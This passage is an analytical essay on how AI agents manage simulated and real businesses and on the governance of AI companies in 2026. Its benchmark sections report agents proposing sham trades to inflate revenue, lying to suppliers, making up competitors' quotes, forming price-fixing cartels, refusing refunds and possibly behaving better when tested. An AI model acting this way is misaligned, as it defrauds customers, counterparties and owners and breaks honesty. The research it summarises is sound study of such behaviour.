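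A protected firm, by definition, faces no third seller. Damages could still work, but the regulator in this experiment knew the exact competitive price, whereas regulators of the Bell System had to rely largely on the company's own figures.

### A coffee trade with six agents

Setting a price is a small part of running a firm. *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) simulated a supply chain with two farmers, two roasters and two retailers. Each firm had its own agent and $7,000, and could trade with or write to any of the others. The researchers tested eight models by having each run one roaster for 90 simulated days while Claude Sonnet 5.5 ran the other five firms.

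| Manager of the roaster | Average net income | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $15,925 | 52% |
| GPT-6 Astra | $14,369 | 40% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $5,577 | 24% |
| Simple fixed rules | $3,163 | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −$210 | 8% |

Sonnet 5.5 did best partly because it haggled harder. Its offers for raw coffee averaged 15% below the farmers' asking price, compared with 2 to 9% for the other models. Farmers turned down more of its offers, but they also lowered their prices, and Sonnet paid about $4 a kilogram while the others paid $5 to $7. Sugiura and colleagues conclude that its lead was largely a transfer from the farms, because the farmers had only two buyers. This is the clearest case in these experiments of an agent using power over people with few alternatives, although the farmers were also software.

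None of the models cheated in these runs. The researchers then gave both roasters a revenue target of $20,000 in 30 days, higher than any model had reached without one, and told them that a manager who missed it would lose the job. With this target, GPT-6 Astra proposed a sham trade in which each roaster would sell the other 30 kilograms of coffee at $1,000 a kilogram, about 60 times the market price. Both would book $30,000 of revenue without earning anything.

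Whether the sham swap went ahead depended on which model ran the other roaster. A second GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3.1 Pro each took part in all three runs, and Gemini 3.8 Flash took part in two of three. Sonnet 5.5 had the same target but always refused, replying that the swap would "book revenue that has no real economic substance".

The researchers also tried giving the agents a profit target, under accounting rules that didn't mark down overpriced stock. Two GPT-6 Astra agents sold each other a kilogram of raw coffee for $12,000. One of them later refused real orders from both shops because filling them would have used up the kilogram that inflated its accounts.

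Adding one sentence to the instructions, either a warning about audits or a ban on fraud, stopped the trades at inflated prices. Garra's warning about monitoring worked less well against high prices. A likely reason is that an agent can recognise a fake sale as fraud more easily than it can see an offence in a price that has drifted upwards.

Tyler Fehrman was able to expose the bribery in Ohio because the scheme needed his help. GPT-6 Astra's sham also needed a partner, because it required two companies, and it stopped when the partner refused. If a firm with one AI manager could commit a fraud alone, nobody else would have to agree to it, so nobody could stop it by refusing.

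### Managers that lose money

Some AI managers do badly for reasons unrelated to greed. *Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026), by a team mostly at the Chinese company Alibaba, describes a simulated import-export shop with real product listings, changing tariffs and rival sellers. An agent has to find suppliers, buy stock before it knows what will sell, answer customers and get legal approval for each market it enters.

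Across 15 models, 51% of runs lost money. Average final wealth ranged from $20,856 for the weakest model to $188,488 for the best, and a strategy designed by human experts earned more than twice the best model's average. Some of the weaker models were also fined for breaking the rules. These violations appear alongside idle money and needless price cuts, so at least some may have been oversights rather than deliberate.

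AI agents can still run a firm poorly when it has no rivals. In *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), one agent manages 20 vending machines for 180 simulated days with no competing firm. Four of the five models tested earned less than a simple set of stock-control rules. The five included Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, which are recent and strong models.

Managerial slack is hard to measure in AI agents. If a human manager with no rivals lets stock expire, laziness is a reasonable guess, but an AI manager might do the same because it can't plan deliveries. To distinguish slack from inability, a researcher would have to show that the same model does the job properly under pressure.

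### Refunds, invented quotes and broken truces

The best-known tests of AI managers come from Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI agents. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the company's benchmark of the same name, in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine for a year and deals with difficult suppliers, late deliveries and daily fees. The agent starts with $500, and its score is the money it has at the end. In the Arena version, several agents run machines at the same location and can trade or exchange messages.

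The Arena puts its agents under a lot of pressure. The page *Andon Labs*, which summarises Anthropic's report on a model called Mythos Preview, describes instructions that threatened to shut down all but the most profitable agents.

In an experiment in early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 made more money than its rivals and treated almost everyone badly. The website Claude World recounts that the model refused refunds and listed this among its successes at the end of the experiment's year. It got a 40% discount from one supplier after falsely claiming to buy only from them. It also recruited its three competitors into a price-fixing scheme.

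Later models didn't improve steadily:

- **Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026)** still joined some price cartels, but fewer than earlier models. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that it also earned less.
- **Claude Fable 5 (June 2026)** lied to a supplier about a cheaper competing quote. In other business simulations it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*.
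- **Claude Opus 5 (July 2026)** made up competitors' quotes and broke 11 truces with rivals, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. It noted at one point that price-fixing could break American antitrust law, but later moved towards similar schemes anyway.

Fable 5 also planned to turn a competitor into a customer that depended on it for stock, which it described as "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". The agent had no secure rent and was trying to create one, as the merged American firms of 1900 did when they bought up raw materials.

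The July round suggests that this conduct wasn't necessary for success. GPT-5.6 Sol finished first with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200, according to the Japanese site TechFeed. Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds over six runs, while Sol paid $655. If Sol's figure covers the same six runs, its refunds averaged about $110 a run, or 1.5% of its final balance.

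Sol was less fair to its rivals. All three agents bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15. According to a news report quoted in Reece (2026), Sol then immediately cut its own price to $2.14. This reduced its margin from 65 cents a bottle to 64 and made it the cheapest seller.

The refund results are the most informative part of these tests for understanding protected firms, because the customers could not retaliate. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that it could save money and effort by ignoring refund emails, since there was no clear penalty. Sol could have done the same but paid the refunds. Becker and Shleifer would expect firms to differ in this way when their controllers have different tastes. In an AI-run firm, those tastes come largely from the company that trained the model.

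### Real shops

In Project Vend, which began in 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude run a small shop with real customers, who bargain differently from simulated ones. Claude chose stock, set prices and handled requests. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) reports that the first phase lost money through mistakes and through discounts that customers had learned to exploit. The second phase went better, but the team changed the model, instructions, tools and roles at once, so nobody can tell which change helped.

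These losses resemble Roe's account of who gets a firm's rent, because the people who could contact the manager and ask for something got it at the owner's expense. An agent that refuses a simulated refund request may still grant one to a persistent person. By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven real vending machines with more than 500 users and over $14,000 in total sales (Andon Labs, *Safety Report August 2025*, 2025). The machines are a useful test of whether agents can serve customers, but they make up a very small business.

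In 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. The company signed a three-year lease and left most other decisions to an AI agent named Luna, including which goods to sell and at what prices. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) reports one of Luna's mistakes, an excessive order of candles. After 13 days, a post in Luna's name, *On Running a Real Business*, reported growing revenue but warned that novelty alone wouldn't sustain the lease.

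Luna still needed human workers, so it posted job advertisements and held phone interviews (blooloop, *Andon Market*), then hired two people full-time. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs formally employs them, with guaranteed pay and full legal protection. A café the company runs in Sweden also passed an inspection by the labour authorities.

These safeguards are good for the staff, but they prevent the experiment from showing how an AI manager would treat workers without them. Luna can't cut the staff's guaranteed pay, and Andon Labs can overrule Luna. Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs expects more disruption from AI companies with no human staff, which would undercut existing firms.

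### After the rivals have gone

A few experiments put an agent in a monopoly, at least briefly. Fish and colleagues used a one-seller market to choose their model, reasoning that an agent that can't price well alone isn't worth testing against a rival. Keppo and colleagues found that their agents got within 5% of the price that maximises a monopolist's profit in a single round. So in a simple market, an agent told to maximise profit behaves much like the textbook monopolist.

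Another experiment, *Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026), produced monopolies by accident. Five firms sell the same product, which costs them $1, for a simulated year. Customers compare a few firms and buy from the cheapest. When Gemini 3 Flash ran the firms, they undercut each other until 87% went bankrupt, and the survivor then charged an average of 3.42 times its cost. With GPT 5.4, 67% went bankrupt and prices reached 3.69 times cost. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, all the firms survived and charged 1.94 times cost.

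There is little evidence that the high prices were exploitation, even though they look like it. Each model had five firms in each of three runs, so these rates imply that only two Gemini firms and five GPT firms survived. With five GPT survivors across three runs, some must have had a rival. Nobody can calculate the monopoly price either, because the published description doesn't give the price at which customers stop buying. A price of 3.42 times cost might therefore be high or low for a monopolist.

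Karten and colleagues also trained a small model to keep its price above cost whatever its competitors did. When some firms used it, 68% of the other firms survived, compared with none before. They call this "economic alignment", and it prevents the crash. But a firm that refuses to follow price cuts also helps its rivals keep prices up, so this training could make an agent a more reliable member of a cartel.

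None of these simulations includes workers who can refuse work. In *AutoVend*, for instance, staff restock any machine for a fixed fee and never quit. The simulated firms therefore face no pressure from workers, but no comparison shows how they would behave if they did.

### Whether an AI manager would want a quiet life

Hicks's monopolist avoids effort because it is unpleasant. An AI manager has no free time or family life to protect. Its conduct comes from its training and instructions, so an instruction to maximise profit might remove the slack that workers in protected firms used to enjoy. Human managers who were safe from takeovers seem to have paid workers slightly more to avoid arguments. By contrast, Sonnet 5.5 kept making low offers even though farmers rejected them, and it got cheaper coffee as a result.

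Other findings suggest something like a quiet life. Many of the agents that Tran and Yu tested followed a fixed rule and ignored what their rivals did. Opus 5 counted the effort of answering customers as a drawback. Agents' effort can also vary, because developers offer settings that limit how much a model reasons before it acts. At the lowest setting in *CoffeeBench*, six of the eight models earned less, and Sonnet 5.5 sold less than half as much coffee.

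The owner usually chooses that setting and pays for it. Running the roaster for 90 days cost $116 in fees with GPT-6 Astra, $42 with Sonnet 5.5 and $2 with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Small mistakes cost a monopolist little, so its owner might reasonably choose a cheaper model. Slack would then come from the owner's decision to save on fees rather than from a manager's wish for rest. Customers could still get careless service, but workers would have no reason to expect an easier pace or higher pay.

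An owner with a secure rent could also afford to give the manager other instructions. A one-sentence instruction was enough to stop fraud in *CoffeeBench*, so an owner who wanted customers treated more fairly could probably achieve that with little effort. An owner could just as easily ask for customers to be treated less fairly. Human managers differ, and some refuse, but a company that used one model everywhere would have managers with the same tendencies in every branch.

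### The experiment that would fill the gap

None of these experiments separates security from rivals and freedom from labour pressure. A simulation like *CoffeeBench* could do so by varying three things independently:

1. **Rivals.** In half of the runs new firms may enter the market, and in the other half they can't. The competitive firm would receive extra cash so that both start equally rich. Otherwise, generosity might reflect wealth instead of security.
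2. **Workers.** In half of the runs the firm needs workers who can quit, bargain or refuse a task. In the other half a machine can replace them at a known cost. Paid volunteers should play the workers, because a language model might accept terms that a person wouldn't.
3. **The goal.** Some managers would have to maximise profit or lose the job. Others would have instructions simply to run the company well.

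Together these make eight combinations. A 90-day run of *CoffeeBench* costs about $124 in fees, so 20 runs of each combination would cost roughly $20,000 per model, plus the volunteers' pay. The researchers would record prices, waste, wages, refunds and any orders that workers refused. They would also need to check that each model can keep costs down under pressure, so they don't mistake incompetence for slack.

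Experiments could compare an AI manager's wage offers with the figures in the earlier bargaining example. There, a worker's wage rises from 51 to 81 when the firm becomes a monopoly, but if a machine can do the job for 40, the wage is 33 with or without the monopoly. An AI manager that paid 81 even with the machine available would be choosing to share the firm's rent. If it did so only when told to run the company well, its generosity would depend on its instructions, and the owner could end it by changing a sentence in them.

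The hardest part would be convincing the agent that its firm's rents are secure. An agent that has read about thousands of businesses may expect a rival to appear even if its instructions rule one out. It may also behave unusually well if it recognises that it is being tested. Longer runs would help with the first problem, since the agent could see year after year that no rival entered. For the second, researchers could compare the simulation with a real shop, but they would not have a real monopoly to compare it with.

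## AI companies in 2026 and who can restrain them

No large AI company has handed its management over to AI, so people inside and outside these firms can still restrain them. Chip suppliers have earned most of the profit so far, while the laboratories that build the models face strong competition. Employees have forced a leading AI company to change course at least twice, but both cases happened before AI wrote most of the laboratories' code. Ordinary shareholders have almost no say at Anthropic, and a non-profit foundation controls OpenAI's board.

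### Chips earn more than models

Nvidia designs most of the chips that train and run large AI models. In November 2026 it reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion and net income of $65.3 billion, or 56% of revenue. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion and an adjusted operating margin of 11%, which is a profit of about $1.8 billion. Nvidia's profit was roughly 35 times as large. The actual difference is probably greater, because adjusted figures usually leave out some costs and Anthropic's is before tax.

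Anthropic also reported an accounting loss of about $80 billion, which is a poor measure of how its business is doing. It had borrowed money on notes that convert into shares. When the shares rose in value, so did the notes, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss. Its cash flow in the first half of the year was a positive $3.9 billion.

Much of what customers pay a laboratory goes to its suppliers. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, puts Anthropic's contractual commitments at roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all for computing. About $70.7 billion of this falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, but at its third-quarter pace Anthropic would take in about $67 billion over a year. It must therefore keep growing quickly or spend its investors' money, which it has plenty of for now. Its initial public offering (IPO) in November raised a record $81.3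 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026), and Zinner reports that a private sale to suppliers and other fees and options brought the amount it kept to about $117 billion.

Nvidia's profits may partly reflect a temporary shortage of chips, so they don't prove that its rent is secure. Its best protection is probably the software that developers have built around its products, which makes switching expensive. But a 56% margin gives its customers a strong reason to look elsewhere, and Google, Amazon and AMD supply alternatives. If one of them succeeds, it may take over some of Nvidia's rent. The laboratories would gain only if the suppliers competed hard enough to bring prices down.

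### Whether one laboratory could pull away

In *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024), Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra gave several reasons to expect a few firms to dominate the market for large models. A model costs a great deal to develop but little to serve to one more customer. Suppose development costs $10 billion and serving a customer costs $20 a year. A firm with 100 million customers needs $120 from each to cover its costs in the first year, while a firm with a billion needs only $30. The same model can also write code, answer patients' questions and translate contracts, so one firm can spread the development cost over many industries.

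Korinek and Vipra also worried that the market might tip, meaning that a small lead would grow until rivals could no longer catch up. They saw another danger in companies that own several stages of production. For example, a cloud provider that also sells models could favour its own models over those of competitors.

They described competition at the time as fierce, and it still is in 2026. Stanford's AI Index for 2025 reports that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell from $20 to 7 cents per million tokens in under two years. Open-weight models, which anybody can download and run, are only months behind the best closed ones. The lead also changes often. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter of 2026, which Mowshowitz considers disappointing because the company was struggling against OpenAI and others.

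The profits from a laboratory's lead therefore look more like the innovator's profits that Schumpeter described than like a railway's monopoly profits. They are high until imitators arrive, and the laboratory has to spend the $10 billion again on its next model.

Fierce competition between models can hide concentration elsewhere. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, points out that several competing models may all depend on the same cloud provider or chip supplier. Customers who have adapted their data, security and staff training to one provider find it expensive to leave, even if a better model exists. The review collects examples but doesn't measure how common this is.

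One company could still come to dominate the AI market. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve the next generation of AI, and the company told investors that it would lose to its rivals without this. If a better model greatly speeds up work on its successor, a lead of a few months could become permanent, unless rivals' models speed up their work just as much. Price cuts so far don't show that competition will last, because firms may accept small profits now in the hope of dominating later.

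Insecure rents can harm the public as well as help it. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), wonders whether American laboratories will loosen their models' safeguards as they compete with Chinese open models that refuse fewer requests. Shleifer described the same pressure on firms to behave in ways that cost them less.

### Two staff revolts

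In 2017 Google began helping the US Defense Department analyse drone footage with AI under Project Maven. When staff found out, about 4,000 of them signed a petition against it and around a dozen resigned. In June 2018 Google told employees that it wouldn't renew the contract. A week later it published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

The staff won a real concession, but it cost Google fairly little. Internal emails leaked at the time suggested the work might grow to $250 million a year, about 0.2% of Google's 2018 revenue. Losing scarce AI researchers could easily have cost more. The staff also changed only what Google did, and other contractors, including Palantir, carried on with Maven.

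The revolt at OpenAI was over control of the company. On November 17, 2023, its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with its members. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned after four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. Stokel-Walker (2026) notes in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that investors also put heavy pressure on the board, and that an independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than a dispute about safety.

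The OpenAI staff had nearly ideal conditions for bargaining. Almost all of them acted together, another employer was ready to hire them, and the company was worth little without them. They also had money at stake, because many of them could have sold stock in a planned sale that valued the company at about $86 billion.

The employee revolt at Google restrained management, whereas the one at OpenAI helped reinstate the chief executive after the board that was supposed to restrain him had fired him. Workers can stop a firm from doing things they dislike, but what they want may not be in the public interest, particularly when they own shares.

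### Staff leverage when AI writes the code

Little direct evidence shows whether employees could still do this. Nobody can rerun the events of 2023 with today's coding systems, and most signs of change have other possible causes.

Google's staff seem to have lost influence over the company before AI could do much of their work. In April 2024 Google dismissed 28 employees after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government, and more in the following days. In February 2025 it dropped its promise, made after Maven, not to develop AI for weapons. Layoffs across the technology industry had already made it riskier to defy an employer, so AI probably isn't the main reason for either event.

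The evidence links AI more directly to job losses among junior programmers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) that employment of American software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022, while older developers did much better. Higher interest rates and over-hiring during the pandemic may explain some of the fall, and the study covers the whole economy, not AI laboratories specifically. Still, young engineers who consider resigning in protest now have fewer other jobs available to them.

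A few senior researchers, by contrast, were hard to replace and could command very high pay. In June 2025 Altman said that Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. As the chief executive of a rival, he isn't a neutral source, but Meta did hire several well-known researchers that summer on extraordinary terms.

This fits the earlier example of a plant's last ten irreplaceable workers, whose pay rose. But such people may be less useful as a restraint. If a laboratory needs 700 people and could keep them quiet with $20 million each, that would cost $14 billion. If it needs only 70, it would cost $1.4 billion, and managers would face fewer people who might object on grounds of conscience.

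Those last few people could also lose their leverage if the laboratories automate research. Anthropic plans to have AI systems build their own successors, which would, among other effects, reduce its need for the people who could object.

### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic described its new control structure in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26. In *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Lichtenberg (2026) counts five kinds of stock, only one of which the public can buy.

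| Class | Holder | Power |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | 49.9% of the general vote between them |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of the seven directors |
| E | Employees | Votes on specified protections |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | A share of the profits but no general vote |

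The general vote elects the other three directors, so the founders can fill those seats whatever the public wants. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of up to five people with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* presents it as a way to keep the company to its stated mission of developing advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The trust's current members include Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank, and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Members serve one-year terms, renewable without limit, and choose their own successors.

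On paper, Anthropic's trust could overrule management by appointing four directors who would then dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. But *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that, under the filing, the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management. Kevin Frazier, a law professor interviewed by Stokel-Walker, found no explicit rule that the board must decide whether to release a dangerous model.

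The trust's majority also depends on one seat that it doesn't fully control. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch's reporting, explains that the board's nominating committee may refuse to approve the trust's choice for one of its four directors and put the matter to an employee vote. The committee may do the same if the trust removes that director without alleging misconduct. The trust therefore firmly controls three seats, the founders can fill three, and employees may decide the seventh in a dispute. Mowshowitz concludes that founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

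The nominating committee includes Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, stock exchange rules normally require independent directors on that committee. Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power makes it a "controlled company". This exemption, designed for firms with a dominant owner, has let a manager join the committee that can challenge the trust.

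One of the trust's seats on the board was also empty in October, which left its appointees with three of the six filled seats. Under the charter in force before the IPO, the chief executive could break ties, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). If that rule still applies, the trust has no working majority until it fills the seat.

Employees now have a formal role that OpenAI's staff lacked in 2023, when they could only threaten to leave. This may be a weaker check than it seems, because staff own shares, managers decide whom to hire, and if AI took over most of the work, the voting employees could shrink to a small group close to the founders.

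The two powers end in different ways:

- **The founders' vote** disappears if fewer than three of the seven remain in their holding company for 90 days. They can keep it even after giving away nearly all of their other shares. If most of them can't agree on a decision, their share votes in the same proportions as the public's.
- **The trust's share** has no expiry date. Before the IPO, turning it into ordinary stock required the trust's own consent and large majorities of several classes of shareholder. Loops suspects that the trust agreement also lets a big majority of shareholders dissolve the trust, but the agreement is not public.

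Once the founders' share is gone, directors will serve three-year terms, with about a third of the seats up for election each year. This slows a takeover, because a buyer would have to win more than one annual election. The trust would then be the most powerful body in the company. It is independent, but the founders chose its first members.

### Who controls OpenAI

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The non-profit OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of it and can appoint and remove all of its directors. This power is stronger than the Anthropic trust's because founders and employees cannot vote to block it.

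The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also stop the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds. An agreement with California's attorney general sets out this power, so the attorney general has some basis to object if the company ignores it.

Day to day, according to Stokel-Walker, an internal group assesses each model and recommends safeguards, then Altman or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough to release. To stop a release, the committee would have to overrule him. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they would often be checking decisions they had helped to make. To reduce that problem, the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the foundation's board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings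 but has no vote.

The foundation might agree to give up its rights. The attorneys general of California and Delaware would then probably be the main obstacle, because OpenAI needed both not to oppose its 2025 restructuring. The foundation could also lose its power in practice without any legal change. The old board had a clear right to dismiss Altman, but it lost control of the company within a week of doing so. The new structure doesn't force employees to stay or investors to keep paying for chips if they dislike the foundation's decision.

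### Whether protection from shareholders helps

Both companies argue that ordinary shareholders would push them to put profit before safety. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor quoted by ABC News, gives Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter as an example of this pressure. Musk offered so much more than the company seemed to be worth that its directors could hardly refuse, whatever they thought of him as an owner. Directors of a public benefit corporation may refuse such an offer if they think the buyer would harm the public. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, explains that Anthropic added the trust to this legal form so that someone other than shareholders would choose the directors who make such decisions.

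The public benefit corporation's legal form lets directors serve the public but does little to compel them. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue a company for failing to balance its duties, so a customer or a dismissed worker can't. Public benefit is also much harder to measure than profit, so a board could defend almost any decision as good for humanity. It could even defend building a dangerous model by arguing that a less careful company would otherwise build it first.

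Giving up profit would cost Anthropic's founders little. Lichtenberg reports that they own about 240 million ordinary shares each, or roughly 1.4% of the company. If Anthropic gave up $1 billion of profit, each founder would lose about $14 million, or under $3 million once they had given away 80% of their stock as they have pledged. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO* notes that founders of other technology companies usually own far more. Anthropic's founders would therefore lose little of their own money if the company spent profit on safety tests, or if it lost the same amount to waste, empire building or favouritism.

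Investors have done well from founder control in the past. Jay Ritter, a finance professor whose data Lichtenberg cites, found that since 1980 technology companies with more than one class of stock beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points in their first three years on the market, while those with one class trailed by 2.4 points. But investors accept weak voting rights mainly from companies they are very eager to own, so the better companies may have been the ones able to demand this structure. Share returns also don't measure whether a company kept to its mission.

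The takeover laws of the 1980s are a better guide to slack. Giroud and Mueller found that managers protected by these laws became less efficient only in industries with little competition. If AI laboratories are similar, insulating managers from shareholders does little harm to efficiency while OpenAI, Google and others can take Anthropic's customers. It would matter much more if one laboratory got far ahead, because it would no longer have close rivals and its shareholders would already have lost most of their power. Neither company's structure requires it to give that power back if this happens.

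Investors also keep some influence for as long as a laboratory needs money. Anthropic can ignore its shareholders' votes, but it still needs investors who are willing to buy its next issue of shares. Its suppliers have further rights under their contracts, such as conditions on when it can draw on promised loans. Zinner finds no sign that any supplier has used these rights to pressure the company. The rights are commercial, and a supplier that wants to sell more chips is unlikely to push for caution.

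### Promises to the White House and the antitrust problem

On September 29, 2026, leading AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that six of the companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

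The accord leaves plenty of room for regulatory capture. Auditors could give the government information that doesn't come from the companies alone, but the companies hire the auditors, and the hiring deadline is a month before the deadline for the standards. Because the accord is voluntary, the main penalty for breaking it is likely to be the displeasure of a government that also buys from these firms and regulates them.

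The laboratories could also agree to restrain one another. Each fears losing customers if it slows down alone, and Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a statement that the company won't hold back the most advanced models unless the whole industry does. An agreement might solve the problem Shleifer describes, but it might also be illegal. If three laboratories agreed to delay their best models by six months, customers would have fewer products to choose from and the old models would hold their price for longer, which is the result a cartel would aim for.

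American courts have been unsympathetic to safety as an excuse for limiting competition. A society of engineers banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978, reasoning that the law is based on the assumption that competition is good and that exceptions are up to Congress. Shared methods for testing models are much easier to defend, because they needn't limit what anyone sells.

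In September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported. Public statements are fairly weak evidence of a deal, since executives may hold the same opinion without agreeing to act on it. The companies also disagree about what the law allows. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. In a November report by the US Chamber of Commerce, most of the antitrust experts who answered the question opposed a formal exemption but wanted regulators to offer guidance.

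Their caution is reasonable because companies that meet to discuss one subject can move on to another. In 2010 the US Justice Department made Apple, Google and four other technology companies end agreements not to approach one another's employees. If safety talks led to similar agreements between AI laboratories, researchers would find it harder to move to a competitor, and their ability to leave is one of the remaining restraints on these companies. A narrow antitrust exemption could allow talks about testing and release dates, ban discussion of pay or hiring, and require the companies to publish what they agree.

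### Legal personhood for firms run by AI

All of these restraints depend on people running the firm. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a legal form for firms that people don't run. It starts from the practical problem of holding someone responsible for what AI agents do. If a swarm of AI agents from several companies breaks into a computer network, and some no longer exist when the police arrive, it may be impossible to say which of them did it or who should pay.

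They suggest an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which would work as follows:

1. Identifiable people own the A-corp, but AI systems manage it. It can hold property, make contracts and be sued in its own name.
2. The owner gives an AI manager a secure digital certificate. The law recognises an action as the A-corp's only if it carries that certificate, so every action leads back to the owner.
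3. The manager can pass limited permissions to other AI agents. It has good reason to be careful, because an agent with different goals might waste or steal the money and computing power that the manager needs.
4. If the A-corp causes harm, a court can take its assets. A manager that wants to keep them will therefore avoid causing harm, even if it cares nothing about the law.

Current law is an obstacle to A-corps. Delaware, for example, requires a corporation's directors to be human. Arbel and colleagues argue that the case for A-corps requires only that AI systems pursue goals and respond when somebody makes those goals harder to reach, whether or not the systems are conscious.

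Other scholars would rather the law kept focusing on people. Jack Balkin, a law professor, thinks the key question is how to divide rights and duties among the humans involved. After the European Parliament suggested a similar status for robots in 2017, more than 150 experts signed an open letter against it, partly because manufacturers might use it to escape blame. A-corps partly avoid this problem because each must have a human owner, who could be liable for harm that they could reasonably have prevented. But an owner who leaves everything to the AI may be able to prevent very little harm.

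Fines also work poorly on a firm that can't pay for the damage it does. Suppose an A-corp has $1 million and is considering a plan with a 90% chance of earning $500,000 and a 10% chance of causing $50 million of harm. The expected harm is $5 million, but the A-corp can lose only its $1 million, so it gains $350,000 on average by going ahead. Ordinary companies have the same incentive, but their managers can go to prison, and their employees can refuse to take part or talk to the police. Compulsory insurance would help if insurers could judge the risk.

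Drago and Laine's proposed ban on AI systems owning assets would probably rule out A-corps, and the limits that Kulveit and colleagues favour might too. An A-corp's profits would at least go to its human owners, but the managers and workers it would otherwise have hired would lose influence.

The proposal also relies on competition. Arbel and colleagues expect badly organised A-corps to waste their resources and lose to better ones, so that only those with stable, coherent goals survive. An A-corp with a secure rent could waste a great deal and still survive. And competition would favour coherent, profitable goals, which the public might not choose.
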